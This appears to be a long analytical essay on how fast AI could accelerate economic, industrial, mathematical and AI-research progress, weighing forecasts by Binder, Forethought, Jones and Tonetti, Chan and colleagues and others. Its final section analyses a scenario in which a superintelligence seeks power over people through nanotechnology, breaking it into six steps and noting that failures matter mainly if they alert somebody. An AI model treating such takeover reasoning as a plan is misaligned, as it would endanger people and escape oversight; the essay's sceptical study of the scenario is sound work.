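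In the second stage, robots replace the workers, including the workers who make robots. A network of factories could make the robots together, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought thinks it could double in about one year with today's equipment and plentiful AI.

One estimate of how fast factories could multiply compares their yearly output with their value. US manufacturing uses physical capital worth about twice what it produces in a year, so if it made only more factories and machines, it could double in about two years. Forethought assumes that AI would run the factories two to four times as productively, which shortens the time to a year or less.

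The second estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for another robot. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it could pay back a price of $100,000 in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the factory makes robots for years. Doubling the number of robots every year would require new factories long before the old ones had paid for themselves. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the people who design robots and manage their production.

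Both methods rely on today's prices, which might change a lot if everyone wanted machine tools at once. Forethought is also less sure than its headline figure suggests, since elsewhere in the note it gives "a few years" for the first doublings.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the doubling time halves. Suppose the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings. After nine doublings, which would take five and a quarter years, there would be 512 times as many robots.

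The third stage involves much smaller machines, because small things can copy themselves faster. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as a limit on how fast machines might eventually double. Epoch AI accepts that physical things can multiply as quickly as fruit flies, but considers the flies weak evidence about AI, because they grow from rotting fruit, whereas a machine may need copper, steel and chips.

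### An economy without workers

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminum smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining. He replaces all human labor in the tables with robots and computer chips, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

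Binder finds that an economy in which AI and robots do the work could double roughly every year, using only the production methods of 2017. The present economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and because there would be no one to staff extra factories. Robots remove the second obstacle and add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30 an hour of labor around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from the series that sets out Binder's calculations, the economy would still double in just over two years if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing.

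Yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already mostly heavy industry. The US would first have to build many more machine tools, and Binder expects its electricity generation to take about four years to double, then another two to double again. The first doubling, at about 19 percent a year, has a near precedent. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who works with AI, notes that China's electricity production grew by about 14 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. The later yearly doublings have no such precedent. South Korea's physical capital grew by about 13 percent a year at the peak of its boom, a rate that doubles it in about five and a half years.

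The same essay explains why free skilled labor might matter so much. An MRI scanner can cost more than $1 million, largely because skilled workers make its magnet with specialized equipment that other skilled workers built in small numbers. If AI did their work for almost nothing, complex equipment could become much cheaper even if the metal in it cost as much as before.

Binder's tables show only what an automated economy could do, not whether anyone will manage to automate it. He assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and that people could build suitable robots fairly easily. A commenter introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected similarly that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

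Chips may be another weakness. A reader of the first part of the series suggested that the most advanced chips would limit growth because their factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that increasing the industry's production could make up for longer lead times. But he had not investigated chips in detail, and admitted that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chips with a larger industry. An input can be hard to expand even if it is a small share of the economy, as Huawei's shortage of memory shows.

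### Solar panels that last a year

Energy could also limit growth. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy needed to make another one, an economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than this allows. For steady growth, the limit is:

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system to recover the energy used to build it as quickly as possible. Ordinary panels take about a year to do this, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder's panels would be plastic films less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, built to last one year. Robots would unroll them over the ground and fasten them with steel staples. Each film would contain two layers of perovskites, crystals that absorb light well. Iron batteries would store power for the night, and aluminum cables would carry it 1,000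 kilometres.

This system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Factories, mines and delivery times make doubling slower, and Binder estimates the shortest doubling time at about 16 days, with a range of ten days to a month depending on the design and delays. There seem to be enough materials for a while. Known reserves of iodine and cesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present power use, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid cesium.

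The calculation is good evidence that physics allows very fast growth in energy, but weaker evidence that engineers could achieve it. Nobody has made such panels on a large scale, and researchers have tested the catalyst in the batteries for only hundreds of hours. Other industries would also have to keep up. Binder's tables show that an economy with today's technology could double in about seven months at the fastest, and that free energy would shorten this only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks better technology would speed up mining and smelting too, but is less sure about robots and chips.

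Growth this fast also could not last long. Covering all of Earth's land with the panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today's 18. At 16 days per doubling, that would take less than five months.

In July 2026, Epoch AI called for more studies like Binder's solar study, the only public example it knew of. It objected that forecasters had thought hard about how good AI might become but had hardly asked how difficult particular inventions would be. Writers such as Ajeya Cotra have predicted that a large population of superhuman AIs would develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. Epoch AI proposed that researchers define one technology precisely, state their assumptions about AI, and then estimate how long the AI would take or what resources it would need. They might assume, for instance,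 that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on one H100 chip, then vary the number of AIs, their speed and the machines they control.

These studies could be useful even if nobody can imagine what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build a certain machine within three years, a billion smarter ones presumably could too. The studies are better at showing that something is possible than at ruling it out, because smarter AIs might find a method that the researchers missed. But they would at least show which assumptions the results depend on.

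### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, makes the most detailed case for slow change. Jones also developed the model of inventors sorting through ideas discussed earlier. The paper treats the economy as a large set of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, so those that improve slowly are weak links that limit the gains from improvements elsewhere.

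As a first step, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some of the tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises to this multiple of its former level:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, and Jones and Tonetti assume that all the work people could do remotely makes up about a third. The formula gives these gains:

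| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited remote work of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The estimate that unlimited software would make the US only about 2 percent richer uses a σ of 0.5, and the paper's preferred value gives an even smaller gain. But the calculation covers only the tasks software does now. If better software could drive excavators, that would be a new task, and the 2 percent figure would no longer apply. The calculation also leaves out what people replaced by software could produce in other jobs.

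Jones and Tonetti allow for both in their full model, where new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for research that leads to more ideas. They base the model on US data since 1950. Because no official statistics track how many tasks machines perform, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

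Jones and Tonetti infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that productivity growth since 1950 would have been at least 87 percent lower if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks. This supports their view that a brilliant machine achieves little if it can do only a few things.

They then simulate two futures. In one, machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in private business. In the other, they improve as fast as machines in the computer industry.

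| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining tasks taken over each year at the start | 1.7% | About 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, if machines can do every task |

Infinite income is impossible, so a prediction of it means that the model has stopped working. If people always have to do some tasks, growth eventually slows down in both futures. But in the private-business simulation, whether machines can eventually do everything makes no visible difference for 75 years. Jones (2026) sums up the forecast in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* by saying that growth could "explode — but slowly".

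### How much depends on the pace of automation

The two simulations differ so much mainly because machines take over tasks at different speeds. At 1.7 percent a year, machines need about 41 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do, compared with 17 years at 4 percent. If general-purpose robots arrived around 2030 and could do most manual work, this shift might take only a few years, and neither simulation would be a good guide.

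Jones and Tonetti's own mathematics shows how sensitive the result is. They give an approximate test of whether growth can accelerate without limit:

(people's yearly improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial growth rate

Growth explodes if the answer is above 1. With improvement of 0.5 percent, σ of 0.3 and initial growth of 3 percent, this happens when the automation rate exceeds 1.75 percent. The measured rate for private business is just below that, at 1.7 percent, so the past gives little assurance that growth will stay moderate in the very long run. The past is better evidence that an acceleration would be slow, because even in the computer-industry simulation growth takes more than three decades to explode.

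The measured pace may also be wrong. If ChatGPT's figure is twice the true one, machines' estimated lead over people in private business falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and the numbers have already changed. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, reports a lead of 5 points and an automation rate of 2 percent.

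Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the model reasonable for measuring past automation but sees little in it that is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task by a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that held them back. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a separate kind of labor that companies could multiply by investing. He also doubts that numbers estimated from the past 40 years or more will still hold if AI changes how scientists find ideas.

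These are good reasons to doubt the forecast's dates, but Coey has not shown what the dates would be instead, and he accepts that "it takes a model to beat a model". Digital workers would also help only with tasks a computer can do, so manual tasks would still limit production until robots could take them over.

The disagreement with Binder is partly about what to measure. Jones and Tonetti forecast income, which includes services such as running a kindergarten or caring for a confused patient. Binder forecasts physical output, and says factories would multiply just as fast whether or not AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Both forecasts could be right, because if robots made steel and machines almost free, people would spend most of their money on whatever still needed a person, and average income might grow slowly while the number of factories doubled every year. Premise 4 concerns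 the supply of equipment, materials and energy, so Binder's measure fits it better.

But tasks that are hard to automate, such as repairing a cable inside a cramped machine, could limit factory production too. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers replaced by robots elsewhere could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This argument is strong for tasks that most people can learn, especially with an AI to guide them, but weaker for tasks that take years of practice or jobs in places where few people want to work.

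### Two pictures of growth

Vinding uses two simple models to describe the wider disagreement. In the first, people's cognitive abilities are by far the main bottleneck to economic and technological growth. Once machines surpass people in enough of these abilities, the bottleneck disappears and the economy starts doubling within months or weeks. In the second, growth comes from the whole stock of tools, of which people are one important part among many. When machines surpass people, the other bottlenecks remain, so Vinding expects growth to continue roughly along existing trends.

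Vinding prefers the second model, mainly because growth has slowed while computers have become superhuman at more and more tasks. The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year on average in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. It has doubled about three times since 1960, and Vinding says growth had always sped up over that many doublings before. Many technologies also have little room to improve. Electric motors, for example, already turn about 90 percent of the energy they use into motion.

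Vinding considers each of these observations weak evidence on its own. The slowdown is evidence against the idea that every gain in machine ability speeds up growth, but not against the idea that growth takes off only when machines can do nearly everything. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth can stay modest for decades before the last weak links disappear. The limits on efficiency matter less if the economy can build more motors.

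Binder's forecast fits each model only in part. The economy he describes needs no superintelligence or new inventions. It grows because tools make more tools, which is close to Vinding's account of progress. Yet he expects it to double every year, because he thinks human labor has been the only input that tools could not produce. So even if achievement depends on the whole stock of tools, that stock could still grow quickly. Vinding would also have to show that some other input, such as energy or chips, would hold growth near its present rate after robots had replaced the workers.

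### Mines, land, permits and customers

Mining seems unlikely to be that input, at least at first. It accounts for only about 1 percent of US output. Binder estimates that poorer ores would require two to three times as much equipment for metals such as copper and nickel, which would lower his maximum growth rate only slightly. Oil is scarcer, since building a capital stock four times as large with today's methods would use up most of what remains. If the economy switched to solar or nuclear power at today's costs, it would double in closer to two years than one. These estimates cover only costs, and even a mine that is cheap to run may take a long time to open.

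Permits could cause longer delays. Tesla built a factory in Shanghai in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and a government can refuse permission altogether. Binder argues that a ban in one place would send the robots and the profits somewhere else. This competition makes it likely that some government would eventually say yes, but the timing is uncertain. If production doubles every year, a two-year delay leaves it at a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

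It is also unclear who would want so many goods. One reader of Binder's series asked, "who is buying a car every other day?", and others suggested that governments could always use more weapons. Ordinary demand could absorb the first three or four doublings, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An industrial explosion that lasted longer would need some other purpose.

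Some observations would help decide between the forecasts. If machines began to take over 5 or 10 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, especially repairs and construction in unfamiliar places, Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation would look wrong. A rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be weaker evidence, because small numbers double easily. It would be stronger evidence if the number of factory robots, already in the millions, started to double every year or two, or if robots built and maintained most of their own equipment without help.

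Electricity production is another test, because nearly every industry needs electricity. If it grew 20 percent a year for several years in a large economy, that would be hard to reconcile with Vinding's second model. If AI could do almost any remote job and electricity production still grew by only a few percent a year, Binder's forecast would look doubtful, unless governments had deliberately held back construction.

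Prices could be misleading at first. Binder expects machines and construction workers to become more expensive early in an industrial explosion, as investors compete for them, and a sceptic would expect the same from a lasting shortage. A few years later, machines would be getting cheaper if the new factories had opened, whereas in a lasting shortage buyers would still be waiting for them.

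## Mathematics and AI research, where thought needs little but computers

The main equipment for proving theorems or finding better ways to train AI is a computer. If physical inputs and slow experiments are what limit a very able mind, more ability should produce results quickly in these two fields. This happened in mathematics in 2026. AI research is harder to judge, and more depends on it, because people could use a better AI in every other field.

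### Hundreds of results at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so about one in eleven yielded a solution or some progress. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

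On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky had included such a proof in his list of gifts that sound wrong when someone promises them all at once. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer, but irregularly, as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number, and the hypothesis limits how wrong that estimate can be. Up to a trillion, for example, there are nearly 38 billion primes, and the hypothesis limits the error to about one million.

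Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and had confirmed by the next day that every step was valid.

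### Cheap failures and quick checks

OpenAI's model failed on about ten problems for every one where it made progress. That success rate is not much better than that of new drugs, about 6 percent of which get through all their trials. But a failed proof uses only some computing time, while a failed drug may take years and many patients to test. Many proofs can also be attempted at the same time, so a modest success rate can produce hundreds of results at once.

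The check also has to be reliable, or people would spend years sorting good proofs from bad ones. Lean does most of this checking. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that it tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, which is far stricter than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. About 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

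Quick checks also help to train the models. A model can attempt a problem, find out whether it succeeded and learn from the result, millions of times, without anyone collecting new data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to this method. In biology, each attempt might involve growing cells, which takes longer.

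### What the proofs still needed

Mathematical research with AI in 2026 took money and earlier human work as well as thought. OpenAI spent millions on the solution it released in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The models had learned from centuries of human mathematics. People also wrote the proof checker Lean and much of its library of definitions and theorems, on which new proofs can build.

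Alpöge also contributed ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered the search towards one where he thought two ideas could be combined. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. It is hard to say how much his guidance mattered, because a less able mathematician might have steered Claude somewhere useless, but a later model might not need steering.

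Nobody yet understands the proof in the way mathematicians usually understand one. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version for people to read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 50 pages a day, reading it would take nearly 14 years. People who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true have their answer, but those who hoped the proof would give them new methods for other problems still have to find them in it, perhaps with more help from AI.

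The proof may also change little outside mathematics at first, because mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true and worked out what followed from it. Turning a theorem into a product still requires all the other inputs, though these may be fairly cheap in fields such as software.

### A chipmaker that improves itself

AI research, unlike mathematics, produces results that can do more of the same research. People who doubt that this leads to runaway progress usually cite Naam's example of Intel, whose chips have long helped its engineers design better chips. In the passage Vinding quotes, Naam says that companies where people and computers work together are already superhuman intelligences. Their positive feedback loops run into negative ones, which "tend to put brakes on growth".

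Chan and colleagues accept that older technologies have had such loops. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who have a commercial interest in the subject. The group thinks AI may differ from chips by taking over more of the work. If computers do 20 percent of the work of designing a chip, doubling their speed still leaves the design taking 90 percent as long, and however fast they get, they cannot save more than a fifth of the time. If they do 90 percent of the work, doubling their speed cuts the time to 55 percent.

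The other difference is that a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, but has to wait years for the factories that make a better chip.

AI's share of the work is growing. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. By Amdahl's law, even if that 26 percent took no time, research and development as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast, so the share of code overstates the gain. But the share completed with only high-level supervision rose by 25 percentage points in five months, so it may not stay low for long.

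If AI could do all the research as well as a human expert, and cost no more to run than today's models, a single company could have the equivalent of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a person a working day. That works out to 20 million researchers, though they say the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. However, the more computers a company uses to run AI researchers, the fewer it has left for their experiments.

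### When progress speeds itself up

A number called the returns to research, r, indicates whether such a workforce would make progress faster and faster. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a definition in which doubling the research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. More efficient software needs less computing for the same performance.

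Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If r is 1.5, doubling the research makes the software 2.8 times as efficient. The company can then run 2.8 times as many researchers, so the next round of progress is bigger than the last. If r is 0.7, doubling the research makes the software only 1.6 times as efficient, and each round is smaller than the one before. In mathematical form:

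growth rate of efficiency = c × A^(λ − β), where r = λ/β

Here A is the software's efficiency and c is a constant. λ measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as the software improves.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make r about 1.4. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. The table compares their case with two others with the same β and starting pace.

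| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 16 days | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 0.6 | 4.5 months | 13 months | 3.3 years | 12.6 years |

With an r of 1.4, progress after 17 months would be more than ten times as fast as today. If doubling times kept shrinking in this way, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

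### Measuring the returns

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields, mainly by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of published papers grew. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent ranges are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Only the range for language models excludes an r below 1.

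Counting papers is a rough way to measure research. For example, language models use a technique called residual connections, which owes a lot to work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language leaves out some of the effort behind these models. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on how fast OpenAI's computing, staff and software efficiency had grown. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

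The estimates may be too high because computing power grew over the same period. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models much more than small ones, so some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on having more computers each year. On the other hand, the estimates treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more researchers. If a brilliant researcher can do things that no number of mediocre ones can, the returns may be higher than estimated.

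In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could sustain rapid growth, partly because good ideas become harder to find. There is good evidence for this, including *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

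But r already allows for this, through β. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while the research effort doubled about four times, so the returns were around five, far above 1, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. This did not lead to runaway growth at Intel because better chips did not produce more engineers. If AI could do the engineers' work, better software would in effect produce more of them.

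The same test applies to Naam's argument that minds get harder to design as they get better. Gwern quotes him describing a reader's spreadsheet in which growth died out under nearly every assumption. If making a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard, r is 0.5 and growth dies out. But Naam based that difficulty on an analogy with problems in chemistry, not on measurements of AI research. Measured values of r are mostly higher, although they describe software efficiency, and nobody knows how to convert that into intelligence.

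Another of Thorstad's reasons is that exponential growth in computing has brought much slower growth in performance. In chess, for example, ratings have risen by a roughly steady amount with each doubling of computing power. This is partly because of how the Elo scale works. Every 400 points added to a player's rating multiply the ratio of their expected score to their opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The right scale depends on what people want to achieve with the ability.

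### Research on a fixed number of computers

Better software can multiply AI researchers but not the computers on which they test their ideas. How much this matters depends on how easily thought can replace experiments, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is exactly 1 and computing accounts for two-thirds of the research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, their values of r have to be divided by three, which puts all of them below 1.

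Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing can easily replace researchers, the companies should have bought a lot more computing per employee as its relative price fell. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

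Their first model uses the total amount of computing available for research. It estimates σ at 2.58, so computing and researchers replace each other well, and an explosion on fixed computers would be possible if r were high enough. Their second model uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. This model estimates σ at −0.10, an impossible value, but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, any number of extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

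The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most of the companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of what the companies used to train their models. They took this fraction from a report about OpenAI in 2024, but a later estimate put experiments at 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing that year. A wrong fraction would not affect the results if it stayed the same over time, but a changing one could. The second model depends on the number of large experiments, which never changes if the fraction is fixed.

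The second model has some independent support. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large AI models most also take the most computing to find and confirm. But developers can already predict some results at large scale from very small experiments, and better researchers might learn to predict more.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu object that it also makes the largest models more powerful for the same amount of computing. If a company uses the whole gain to train a more powerful model, and its experiments have to use correspondingly more powerful models, it can run no more experiments than before. The company could stop making its largest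 models more powerful for a while, but it would give up part of the progress it wanted.

A low σ puts a ceiling on how much AI researchers can speed up progress, but that ceiling could still be high unless σ is very low. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The formula used earlier, with equal weights, gives 32. At that speed, a year's progress would take about 12 days.

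In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom, Sebastian Benthall argued that a machine could improve its predictions, which he considered a central part of intelligence, only so far by rewriting its own program. After that, it would need more data or hardware, which it could not get by thinking. Such a limit must exist, but programmers were not close to it in 2019, since better methods reduced the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700 between then and 2026. Benthall's argument is also weaker in mathematics and programming, where models can produce much of their own data, than in fields where data come from slow experiments.

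Ho and Whitfill think the best way to make progress on the question is to run experiments, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams and comparing what they discover. Only a few companies could afford to test ideas at the largest scale.

### How close the loop is

In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI had already begun to accelerate itself without more people or computers. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 6.5 points have to make research at least 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15 percent more productive per point.

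The actual productivity gain seems to have been smaller. Claude's score rose 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that an AI model made them about four times as productive. That works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but was getting stronger.

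Their threshold assumes that r is 1. If r were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would be about 8 percent a point, and the engineers' figure would just exceed it. So the uncertainty about r is enough to change the answer, even apart from the uncertainty about how much the engineers exaggerated.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) divides AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improved, research would eventually have to wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. Improving only capability would spread the same computers over more tasks without adding any AI researchers. An intelligence explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both.

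| | Best estimate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. He warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. The simulations are more useful for identifying which of the two returns is likely to fall short. Efficiency was the lower one in 80 percent of them, and knowing its rate of improvement exactly would remove about 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

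The estimate for capability may be too optimistic. Tadepalli judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, of the longest tasks that models complete with a success rate of about 50 percent. Since 2023, that length has doubled every 131 days. By his calculation, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. If that continued for two years, less than 1 percent of the work that now requires people would still require them. However, some short tasks may be hard for AI for other reasons, such as requiring good judgment about which idea to pursue.

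His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use, so it cannot settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised. A lack of experiments could prevent an explosion even if both of his returns were well above 1.

### From software to other fields

When ability is the scarce input, it can produce results within weeks, as it has in mathematics. We can infer little from this about how much ability helps when something else is scarce. At OpenAI's success rate of one in eleven, a laboratory running month-long tests one at a time would wait an average of eleven months for its first success.

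AI research produces only software, but like those other fields it needs a physical input, in this case computers for experiments. The main dispute about AI research is over this input. A company that runs short of computers has to wait for more chips. If a fixed stock of computers can slow programmers, a fixed number of laboratories could presumably slow chemists at least as much.

Success in AI research could still help with physical work, because machines run on software. Figure's household robots, for example, owed most of their success to training on human behavior, not to better motors. But Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow abilities that help to improve AI are likely to accelerate before the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Reed similarly holds that skills outside software need their own supply of real problems. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress could reach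 the broad abilities if a system working on narrow problems discovered how to learn on the job from very few examples.

So far, little of the progress has reached the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. Most of that period came before AI could do much work on its own, so the survey is a poor guide to what more recent models might do.

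Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion, but they accept that AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. In their example, AI progress becomes ten times as fast over 17 months. If those months had begun in September 2026, when the first patient in the final trial of rentosertib took a dose, the trial's main results would still be about 20 months away at the end of them.

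## Whether greater intelligence quickly becomes power

The delays that slow a new drug might also slow an AI that wanted power over people. On The Technium, Kelly attacked a scenario in which a new superintelligence obtains advanced nanotechnology within days. In 2022, Yudkowsky described a similar scenario as the least a superintelligence could do if it wanted to kill everyone. The forum post *Contra EY* replied that such a plan would take decades of trial and error.

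### Six steps to a working machine

The scenario has roughly six steps, and each needs something besides thought.

| Step | What it needs besides thought |
|---|---|
| Gather computing power | Other people's computers and electricity |
| Design the parts | Earlier measurements, and perhaps new ones |
| Get laboratories to make the parts | Equipment, chemicals and staff who accept the order |
| Put the parts together | Delivery, and somebody's hands |
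| Obtain a working device | A design that works the first time, or time for more attempts |
| Build more advanced machines | Materials, energy and further tests |

If each step had an 80 percent chance of succeeding, the whole plan would work only about one time in four. A superintelligence could try again, so a failure would mainly delay it, unless the failure alerted somebody.

The essay Kelly took the scenario from says even humans could probably solve the difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it". Kelly objects that without experiments, prototypes and failures, an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results".

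How long the failures would take depends on how often a design works, which nobody knows for a kind of machine that hasn't been built. Suppose each attempt takes two days, as in the scenario, and a dozen laboratories work at once. If one design in 20 works, the first success comes after about four days on average, but if only one in 1,000 works, it takes five and a half months. Advanced machines would probably also need several inventions that build on one another. Ten in a row would take about six weeks if one design in 20 works, and more than four and a half years if one in 1,000 does.

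*Contra EY* argues from history that even very fast projects drew on decades of earlier work. Apollo 8 flew to the moon 134 days after its planners first considered the trip, and Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But aircraft took 27 years to get from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass production, and mRNA vaccines took 36 years from the first laboratory synthesis. *Contra EY* predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

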